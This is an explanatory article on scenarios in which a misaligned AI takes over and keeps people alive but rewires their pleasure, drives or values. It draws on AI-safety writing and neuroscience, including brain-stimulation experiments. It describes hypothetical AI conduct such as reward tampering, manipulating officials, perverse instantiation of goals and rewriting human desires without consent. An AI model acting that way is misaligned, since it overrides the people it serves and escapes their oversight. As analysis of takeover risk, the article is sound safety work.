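# Human survivors altered into contentment by a misaligned AI

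## What it means for people to survive but be altered

In some scenarios, an AI takes control of the world and keeps people alive, but changes their brains, drives or values until they fit its own idea of a good human life. The survivors are fed and content, and they do well by the AI's standard.

Most writing on AI takeover is about death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, classifies possible events in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. Altered survivors are harder to classify because their bodies may still be alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts as death any change made without a person's informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying, or that turns them into "an extremely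 different person". One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of the AI. An estimate of takeover deaths that uses this definition may include people who are biologically alive, so comparing estimates requires knowing whether each one counts them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about AI risk, think survival of any kind is unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Still, survival in an altered form raises questions that extinction does not: whether the altered people are well off, whether they are the same people as before, and whether humanity has survived in them.

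### Misaligned AI and its goals

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what people would want it to pursue. Greenblatt uses the term more narrowly, for systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls. He defines a takeover as such systems seizing effectively all power by some means other than making deals with humans and mostly keeping them. The AI in these scenarios is usually also a superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human. This assumption matters because remaking the minds of a whole population to a specification would require knowledge of the brain that no human has.

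We cannot infer an AI's goals from its high intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives survival as an example of an instrumental goal. Even an AI that places no value on its own existence has an instrumental reason to keep itself running if its final goal lies in the future, because it can do more for that goal by still being around.

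An AI could alter people for instrumental reasons or because it has a final preference about them. Docile humans are less likely to fight back or build a rival, so many misaligned AIs would have an instrumental reason to pacify them. But killing them would serve the same purpose. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart looks easier than watching them forever. A purely instrumental interest in docility therefore gives people little protection once the AI has an easier way to be safe from them. If contented people are instead part of what the AI is ultimately trying to bring about, it has a standing reason both to keep them alive and to keep them contented. Most versions of the scenario depend on a final preference of this kind.

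### Two things called wireheading

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain's reward system. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. Some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* describes an imaginary counter inside the head that registers how satisfied an agent is. If someone turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied although nothing it was trying to achieve has happened. The LessWrong wiki entry *Wireheading* also applies the word to heroin and gambling. It cites some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct, so a stimulated person might be driven to continue without feeling happy.

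AI researchers also use the word "wireheading" for something that need not involve a human brain. An AI trained by reward might gain access to its own reward signal and set it to the maximum. AISafety.info gives "reward tampering" as an overlapping name for this, which is much less confusing. Such an AI might stop doing anything, which would be harmless, or it might try to prevent people from interrupting it. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong observes that we are fairly clear about what wireheading is in a human but much less clear about what it is in a machine. He considers a weather-controlling AI that receives a reward for raising air pressure. If it found a way to raise the reading without raising the pressure, most people would call that tampering, but Armstrong expects even a good definition to leave some intermediate cases ambiguous.

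"Wireheading" can mean an AI tampering with its own reward or an AI altering people to make them feel good. Reward tampering is a fault in how an AI pursues its task, whereas an AI that wireheads people may be pursuing its task well, if the task was to make people feel good.

### Value modification, persuasion and force

Pleasure is only one of the things an AI might change. Value modification means changing what a person cares about by means other than reasons or ordinary experience, such as surgery, drugs or implants.

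Unlike modifying people's values, force restricts what they can do without changing what they want. A prisoner behind a locked door still wants to get out, so the jailer has to keep it locked. If the prisoner's values were successfully modified, the jailer could leave the door unlocked, because the prisoner would prefer to stay.

Persuasion is closer to value modification, so the distinction between them needs more care. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of an AI takeover, describes an AI called Agent-5 winning over American officials through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else and arranges for encouraging evidence to turn up at the right moment. Much of this is dishonest, but it is still persuasion because it works through what the officials believe and could in principle have checked. AI 2027 deliberately leaves out a stronger power,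 the ability to type text that "hacks my brain" and makes the reader betray their country. Such text would arrive by the same channel as an argument, but it would count as value modification because the reader's judgement would have played no part in the result.

There is a grey area between the two. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ways an AI might care about humanity badly, including one in which it lets people grow and change but steers them to develop according to its preferences and not their own. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) lists the manipulation of preferences among the ways of "domesticating" humans. An AI could, for example, choose every book, companion and setback in a child's life so that the child would grow up wanting a particular life. Only ordinary experience would have affected the child's brain,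 so this is not value modification under the definition above, but the outcome could be much the same. Most of the cases that follow avoid this difficulty because the AI acts on the brain or the genes.

Whether a change counts as extinction can also depend on consent. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humans decide, with full information, to turn themselves into something very inhuman. In the scenario considered here, the AI makes that decision.

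### Three theories of welfare

An AI that set out to make people well off would need some account of what that means. Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for what is ultimately good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or merely useful to them. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* still treats this division as standard.

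According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Only believing that they have it isn't enough, so on these theories a woman who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if she is deceived, even if she never finds out.

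According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being manipulated, deceived, or deprived of liberty or dignity.

Philosophers mostly test these theories on people who already have their pleasures and desires. An AI able to rebuild people could change the pleasures and desires themselves, and each theory taken alone would then allow outcomes its defenders did not have in mind. If only pleasure counts, the AI can produce it without the friendships or achievements that usually bring it. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky recalls an early proposal that made a mistake of this kind. It would have trained AIs to recognise smiling faces and used those faces as the reward, so that the mature system would value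 happiness. If only the satisfaction of desire counts, the AI can leave the world as it is and change people's desires to fit it.

An objective list looks safer, particularly one that includes Parfit's evils, because manipulation is one of them. Its weakness is that someone has to write the whole list, and omitting a single item can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that holds every human value except a preference for novelty and steers towards one "best" day, repeated without end. They do not think this plausible, because engineers who could load everything but novelty could almost surely also stop the AI before it went ahead.

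### The four cases

The possible alterations are endless, but four cases cover most of what writers have described.

The bliss case, in which the AI constantly stimulates a person's pleasure system, preserves the least of ordinary life of the four cases. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recounts an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI takes the innocent-sounding instruction "make us happy" literally. It could meet the goal by implanting electrodes in our pleasure centres and running them on a permanent "bliss loop". The LessWrong entry describes a whole civilisation in this condition. Robots feed and maintain the inhabitants, who are as happy as possible but have no art, love or scientific discovery.

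Sedation is a smaller change. The AI dulls fear, anger and ambition and leaves pleasure roughly as it was. A sedated man can cook dinner, follow a conversation and recognise his children, but he no longer becomes alarmed, holds grudges or tries to get ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest how an AI might come to want something like this by comparing it with human conservationists. People who care about preserving nature might still, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least provide anaesthetics where larvae chew through living flesh, and they would think of this as conservation. An AI with one preference for keeping humans and another against distress could likewise remove our grief and rage and think of this as preserving us.

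In the changed-values case, people keep their memory and intellect but now want what the AI supplies. For example, a doctor might have spent twenty years looking for a cure for one disease. After the change, she can still explain the disease and remembers caring about it, but she wants to arrange coloured tiles, and the AI gives her as many as she likes. She is not drugged or dull, and she might argue ably that arranging tiles is the better occupation. Greenblatt's example of a population rewired to approve of the AI is another case of changed values, in which the AI supplies its own rule.

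In the altered-descendants case, the AI breeds or engineers later generations to be content with the life it has prepared for them, and it need not change anyone now alive. One of the two endings of AI 2027 closes with bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", who sit in office-like surroundings and excitedly approve of everything they see on their screens, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives. By then the AI has killed the human population and kept only genomes and brain scans. In a gentler variant, the present generation would live out its natural lifespan and only its children would be altered.

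Writers on this subject repeatedly compare altered humans to domestic animals. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) begins with two happy, well-fed dogs and describes how their wolf ancestors were domesticated without force, by staying close to the campfire. Each generation differed a little from its parents, and no individual wolf had to give anything up. Chickens are a less comfortable precedent. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* points out that farmers bred them for eggs and meat, and that as a result some modern birds grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI that valued humans for some trait other than contentment would likewise clone or engineer "improved" humans with more of that trait. The survivors' descendants would be content only if the AI was breeding for contentment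 or for a trait that produced it.

### Captivity and simulation

A powerful AI could instead keep people alive with their minds intact, and Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples. The AI might separate people so that they cannot kill one another and grant each of them wishes within a fixed energy budget. It might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies alone in a simulated world, where the first to master it would become permanent dictators. Some of these people would live wretched lives, but they would know it and could say so.

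People whose values the AI has rewritten are altered, whether they are biological or simulated and however comfortable they are. Imprisonment alone does not make someone altered. Soares draws a similar distinction in the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*. He does not rule out that some humans end up in an alien zoo or on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". But if an AI cares slightly about something resembling humans and builds an optimised facsimile of them, he does not count that as sparing us.

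## What can be changed in a brain: pleasure, drives and values

Each of the four cases requires an AI to alter people's brains to change how much pleasure they feel, how readily they become afraid or angry, or what they care about. Doctors and scientists have already changed all three, sometimes on purpose and often by accident. None of them could choose the result with any precision, and most of the evidence comes from animals or from patients who were already ill.

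### Rats that stimulated themselves

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put an electrode into a rat's brain and let it wander around an open enclosure. Whenever Olds pressed a button, the rat received a quarter-second burst of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had last received the current.

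In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains with electric current by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats had three hours with the lever working and half an hour with it switched off, and the experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. If the rat pressed more while the lever worked, they took the stimulation to be rewarding. The effects were strongest in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

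Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 of 76 electrode sites scattered through their brains and avoided the current at 11 others. Rats pressed an unrewarded pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that, but with an electrode in the best location they pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour. Hungry rats learned a maze for the current almost as fast as others learned it for food. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, enduring shocks far more painful than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal.

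Olds also wanted to know whether the rats would ever have enough stimulation. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. By contrast, a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all day.

Olds and Milner's 1954 sessions lasted only hours, and the tireless rat of 1958 stopped to sleep, but the experiments are often retold as a story about rats that pressed until they died. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), for example, say in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* that Olds and Milner's rats died of exhaustion. Rats did starve in later experiments, where they had one short period a day with both food and stimulation available and spent it pressing the lever. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a recent review, confirms that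 rats will choose stimulation over food and water. Starvation would be less of a danger in the bliss case, because the AI would feed the survivors.

### Electrodes in people

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, was putting electrodes into people's brains before Olds and Milner published. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) dates the start of the work to 1950 and counts about 100 patients over three decades. Deep brain stimulation delivers current to a chosen region through permanently implanted electrodes. Most histories credit French researchers of the 1980s with inventing it, but proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) credits Heath.

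Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, known in the papers as B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes how Heath gave B-19 a push-button stimulator for limited periods. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, or once every nine seconds on average, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath's team took the device away.

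B-19 comes close to the bliss case but is poor evidence for it. He agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* notes that Heath's patients with schizophrenia felt pleasure but did not improve much, and that complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

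Consent was a problem throughout this period. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) examines a 1963 paper from Heath's group about a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, some of which the researchers had labelled "rewarding" and others "aversive". The 1963 paper does not mention that he consented or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto also discuss a reserved epileptic patient of the Spanish physiologist José Delgado. The man became euphoric within 30 seconds of stimulation and went on to joke and sing loudly. The first time was an accident, but Delgado's team produced the same effect in three sessions, with no record that the patient wanted it.

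Later cases came from ordinary medicine. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She came to use the stimulator all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety.

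Small changes in electrical stimulation of the brain can change a person's mood. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German patient who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik adjusted his stimulator and asked him to rate his feelings out of ten. At 1 volt he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

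They settled on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier". Synofzik refused, and in a 2012 paper he and two colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it. The patient later stopped coming to his check-ups. These ratings come from one ill man over a short session, so they can't show how he would have felt after months at 4 volts. But they show that a doctor can raise a person's reported happiness to the top of the scale by adjusting the voltage, without improving anything else in his life.

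### Wanting without liking

A rat will press a lever thousands of times an hour to receive brain stimulation. This looks more like an urge to search than like satisfaction, because the same stimulation makes animals sniff, explore and work harder for other rewards, as *Seeking motivation and reward* points out. Olds and others at first thought the rats were enjoying it.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review three decades of evidence that the brain handles "wanting" and "liking" separately. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. They argue that "wanting" depends on the chemical messenger dopamine and that "liking" mostly does not.

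Their early experiments used facial expressions to judge pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, a rat without dopamine should stop licking its lips. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions, and the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without making them like it more.

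Lip-licking is an outward sign and cannot prove what a rat feels. Robinson and Berridge are also defending their own theory, and they acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if dopamine supplied pleasure. But evidence from humans supports their theory. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

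Sometimes people do not notice that they want something. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine.

Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. Repeated drug use can leave a vulnerable person's dopamine system oversensitive for months or years, so the craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. Pleasure seems to come from much smaller and more fragile circuits. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes them as a network of small "hedonic hotspots" and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

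The bliss case could therefore go wrong in a way that would be hard to see from outside. If an AI measured happiness by dopamine release, or by how eagerly people sought more stimulation, and then maximised that measure, it could produce people who seemed enthusiastic and craved intensely but enjoyed almost nothing. A superintelligence would presumably know the difference between wanting and liking, but it could still produce this outcome if its goal were to maximise wanting.

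Two of Heath's patients suggest what this might be like. Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks and pressed its septal button more than any other. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The other patient, who had epilepsy, often pressed a button that seemed to bring a memory almost within reach. Heath's report, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

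### Whether constant bliss would last

Even if an AI found the right circuits, the brain might adapt. Repeated doses of a drug have less and less effect, which is called tolerance. In one explanation, opponent-process theory, each drug-induced pleasure triggers an unpleasant reaction that pulls mood back towards its usual level. This reaction grows stronger with repetition, so the drug gives less pleasure and going without it becomes distressing. Robinson and Berridge doubt that avoiding this distress is the main cause of addiction, but they do not dispute that tolerance happens.

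Electrical stimulation may be less prone to tolerance than drugs are. Olds's rats kept pressing at the same rate for months, and one produced the same response every day for eight months. Morphine makes rats more responsive to such stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* reports no tolerance to this effect after several weeks of increasing doses. But these studies measured how hard the rats worked, which is closer to wanting than to liking, so the rats' pleasure could have faded while their pressing stayed constant.

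Doctors disagree about how people would respond to stimulation of the brain's reward system. In a book excerpt published by Nautilus, the neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, tells the science writer Lone Frank that it would produce patients who "demand more and more current". Mayberg's rival Thomas Schläpfer stimulates part of that system in depressed patients, and reports that the worst effect of too much current is a tingling like that of too much coffee. *Bilateral Habenula deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes a trial in seven people, one of whom had a manic episode two months after surgery and needed hospital treatment. The German patient's anxiety at 5 volts also suggests that more current does not always mean more happiness.

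Nobody has kept a person at the top of the scale for years, so it is unknown whether permanent bliss is possible, but there is better evidence for steady contentment. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman of 66 who had hardly ever felt pain or anxiety. She had an unusual deletion next to the gene FAAH, whose enzyme breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and her blood held more of that chemical than usual. She was forgetful, and sometimes she noticed that she had burned herself only by the smell. Her case shows that a human brain can run for decades with very little distress, though not that an AI could safely engineer the same condition in everyone.

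### Dulling fear and anger

Existing drugs only approximate the calm of the sedation case. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam strengthen the brain's main inhibitory signal and reduce anxiety within an hour or so. They also cause drowsiness and impair memory. People who take them regularly develop tolerance and dependence, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

Lobotomy was a more permanent intervention. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced it in 1935 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. The operation cut the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, and surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people before drugs replaced it. Many patients became calmer and easier to manage, but many also lost their initiative and emotional depth, and some died or could never look after themselves again.

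A rare disease has produced something closer to the sedation case than any surgery has. It destroyed both amygdalae, small structures involved in detecting threats, in an American woman known as S.M. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house and showing her horror films. She was curious and sometimes excited, but never afraid. Her intelligence was normal and she felt other emotions. Two years later they had her breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and she had a panic attack. So losing her amygdalae took away her fear of snakes and strangers, but terror could still be triggered in at least one other way.

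Neurosurgeons now try to adjust drives with electrodes. In *Treating Aggression and Self-destructive Behaviors by Stimulating the Nucleus Accumbens*, Harat, Kiec and colleagues (2021) followed six patients with severe aggression or self-harm for between two and seven years. They described the clinical data on such treatment as still lacking. Interventions can also strengthen a drive unintentionally. *Hypersexuality After Right Pallidotomy for Parkinson’s Disease* describes a 59-year-old man whose sexuality changed profoundly after surgeons destroyed a small area of his brain to treat his movement problems. *Topographical anatomy of the septum verum and its white matter connections* mentions two elderly men who became hypersexual after the tip of a drainage tube ended up in the septal area.

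### Breeding for tameness

In the altered-descendants case, the AI could produce contented people by choosing who has children. In the best-known selective-breeding experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described the method in 1999. The experimenters started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Every month they offered each cub food while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. They bred only the tamest foxes of each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females.

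By the sixth generation, some fox cubs whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, and the researchers had to add a new category for them, the "domesticated elite". These made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% after forty years. The foxes' stress hormone levels had also fallen sharply, which suggests that they were less frightened, not just better at hiding fear. When the researchers transplanted embryos from tame mothers into aggressive ones, the cubs still grew up tame, so their upbringing could not explain the difference.

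As with the wolves that became dogs, no individual fox had to give anything up. But the foxes are a weaker model than they first appear, because Belyaev did not start with wild animals. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that his founding foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farmers had already bred for decades. Some of the floppy ears and patchy coats that people attribute to selection for tameness may have come from that stock.

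Belyaev also selected for friendliness to humans, not contentment with life in general. Twenty generations of humans would take about 500 years, compared with a few decades for foxes. An AI could go faster by editing genes, if it knew which ones. When geneticists compared tame, aggressive and ordinary farm foxes in 2018, they found 103 regions of the genome that differed between the groups.

### Changes in what people care about

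The changed-values case is the most demanding, because the person's memory and intellect must survive while their concerns change, and the new concerns must be the ones the AI has chosen. Illness often meets the first requirement. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain, and in its behavioural form people may lose sympathy for their families, break social rules or develop odd compulsions while their memory is still fairly good. Bruce Miller and colleagues studied 72 patients with the disease in 2001 and found that seven had changed dramatically in their sense of who they were, some of them in their politics, religion or style of dress. In six of the seven, the damage was worst in the right frontal lobe.

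Damage can also change behaviour without changing what a person believes is right. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had begun to collect child pornography. He knew it was wrong but could not stop himself. The urge went away after surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobe, and returned when the tumour grew back. It is hard to say whether the tumour created a new desire or weakened his control over an old one, and many cases of brain injury are similarly ambiguous.

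Dopamine drugs leave people's intellect more intact. They relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, but some patients develop strong new urges, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of "wanting" would predict. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, and in 7% of the others. The urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose, but while they last, a careful person may gamble away their savings. Doctors don't choose which urge a patient develops. Many patients are also horrified by their behaviour, unlike the doctor in the first section, who can argue ably for arranging coloured tiles.

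Electrodes have had similar effects. The New York Review of Books mentions reports of penny-pinchers who became pathological gamblers after deep brain stimulation. Other changes have been welcome. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) found that a 38-year-old man made more careful choices in a gambling task with his stimulator on than off. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man whose doctors stimulated the same region to treat anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but he largely stopped depending on alcohol. In another case, stimulation for depression relieved a woman's anorexia, although her depression kept coming back. *Losing Meaning* describes a continuing dispute over how often stimulation changes someone's character, and lists patients who reported feeling alienated or "like a robot".

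Heath tried to make B-19 heterosexual by stimulating his septal region, at one point while B-19 had sex with a prostitute Heath had hired. Heath claimed success and said that B-19 went on to have a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review cast doubt on the claim. Even by Heath's account, he had only paired general arousal with a particular situation and hoped that the preference would last.

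Present tools are too coarse to do much better. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that the effect of deep brain stimulation is "far from being understood", and that it alters activity well beyond the region surgeons target. To make a doctor love coloured tiles, an AI would have to know how her brain represents tiles and what makes anything matter to her, then change that without disturbing her memory or reasoning. Neuroscientists cannot yet do any of this.

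## Why changing people can be easier than serving them

An AI that could reshape brains would not have to give people what they want. It could change them until they wanted, or enjoyed, whatever was cheapest to provide. The argument that a misaligned AI would do this has four premises:

1. The AI's goal concerns the condition people are in, such as how much pleasure they feel or how far they get what they want.
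2. The AI has great power over human brains.
3. Changing a person meets the goal at least as well as changing the world around them, and costs less.
4. Nothing else in the AI's goals forbids it.

An AI could alter people without being malicious or making any mistake by its own standard. Suppose its goal is to satisfy as many desires as possible, and two sisters each want to be the sole owner of their late mother's house. The AI can satisfy only one of them, no matter how many resources it has. But if it edits one sister so that she stops caring about the house and wants something it can easily give her, it can satisfy both.

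Even an AI with vast resources has a reason to economise, because whatever it uses for one person it cannot use for another. An AI with a modest goal might also alter people rather than serve them. Bostrom considers an AI that stops once it is, say, 95% sure of having met its goal. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, Bostrom sees no guarantee that such an AI would pick a method humans would find natural. If it only had to make people moderately happy, it might still do so by surgery.

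### Pleasure as a gloss

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider what would happen if a very powerful machine put various moral theories into practice. Both then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They imagine a genie with enormous power to reshape the world, which takes literally whatever moral principles someone gives it and enforces them throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

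It seemed natural at the time to assume that an AI would take its goal literally, because most writers expected programmers to write the goal by hand. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that no computer language has "happiness" among its basic terms. A programmer would have to define it, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Something measurable, such as a pattern of brain activity, would be much easier to write down.

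Muehlhauser and Helm consider an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, defined in terms of neuroscience. According to the research they draw on, a sensation is a pattern of neural activity that is not pleasant in itself. It becomes pleasant when the brain's hedonic hotspots add further activity, which researchers call a "pleasure gloss". The AI could apply the greatest possible gloss to every sensation, so that stubbing a toe would feel as good as anything else. Or it could apply the gloss to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

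In MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, Muehlhauser describes a version in which an AI rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. People now get pleasure from a huge and intricate range of situations, including friendship, music and winning arguments. An AI that left their brains alone would have to keep supplying all of these to billions of people, whereas one that rewired each person once would then only have to supply jars. This form of the bliss case assumes that an AI could overcome whatever adaptation makes lasting pleasure so hard to produce now.

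The same reasoning often implies an outcome with no humans at all. If the AI's goal counts pleasure wherever it occurs, Muehlhauser and Helm expect it to fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one maximally pleasant experience. If the goal is to minimise suffering, the AI could painlessly kill everyone. MIRI adds that an AI aiming to satisfy desires could replace humans with new beings designed to be satisfied in jars. So the four premises lead to altered survivors only if the goal counts the people who already exist, or if altering them takes fewer resources than replacing them. Writers who use the jars as a warning rarely state this extra condition, and it is one reason to expect death more often than contentment.

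### Rewriting desires

An AI with the goal of satisfying human desires could achieve it by changing what people want. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, the AI could rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, then let them do so. This goal might seem safer because the AI would have to pay attention to what people want and make it happen, not just deceive them into thinking it had. Rewiring would meet that requirement, because people would really have everything they wanted.

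Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why changing people could satisfy more desire than a utopia designed around people as they are. One is that people's preferences are incoherent. They cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% of participants chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described as 400 people certainly dying or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. An AI could not build a world that satisfies both preferences, but it could replace them with preferences it can satisfy.

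Their other reason is that people's desires conflict, as the two sisters' do. Many people want to win the same contest, live in the same place or marry the same person. The AI could avoid all such conflicts by making everyone want something that one person can have without depriving another, such as lying on the ground.

Both reasons show that people as they are can't all be completely satisfied, but the shortfall might be small in a rich, well-run world. An AI that cares only about total satisfaction would have a reason to alter people even then. If it also had even a moderate aversion to altering them, it might tolerate a small shortfall. So these arguments depend heavily on the premise that nothing else in the AI's goals forbids the change.

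Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 warning about an advanced AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". This could happen if the AI valued the fulfilment of human values, whatever they happened to be. Chalmers compared this design with an AI that directly valued things humans value, such as scientific progress. That AI would gain nothing by making people stop caring about science, but Chalmers thought people might find themselves competing with it for the things they both valued.

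### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI achieves a goal in a way that fits the goal's definition but defeats its purpose. In one of his examples, summarised by Danaher for the IEET, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. It paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile, which is quicker and more reliable than joking. The programmers then tell it to make people smile without interfering with their facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes, as in the bliss case.

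Each correction rules out one method and leaves the AI with the same incentive to find another. Danaher argues that the programmers are surprised because people think through filters, some innate and some learned, that stop us from considering most of the ways to do something. An AI without those filters might find paralysis perfectly sensible.

The worry is much older than research on AI safety. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions genies and King Midas, and gives Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as a version with machines. In the story, robots built to guard people from harm forbid them anything risky and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy.

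Prohibitions can fail in the same way as goals. MIRI considers an AI built to avoid harming people. If its designers defined harm as pain, the AI could rewire people to feel none, and if they defined it as frustrated desires, the AI could rewire the desires. MIRI compares trying to list everything the AI must not do to writing a cake recipe that begins "Don't use avocados" and is never finished.

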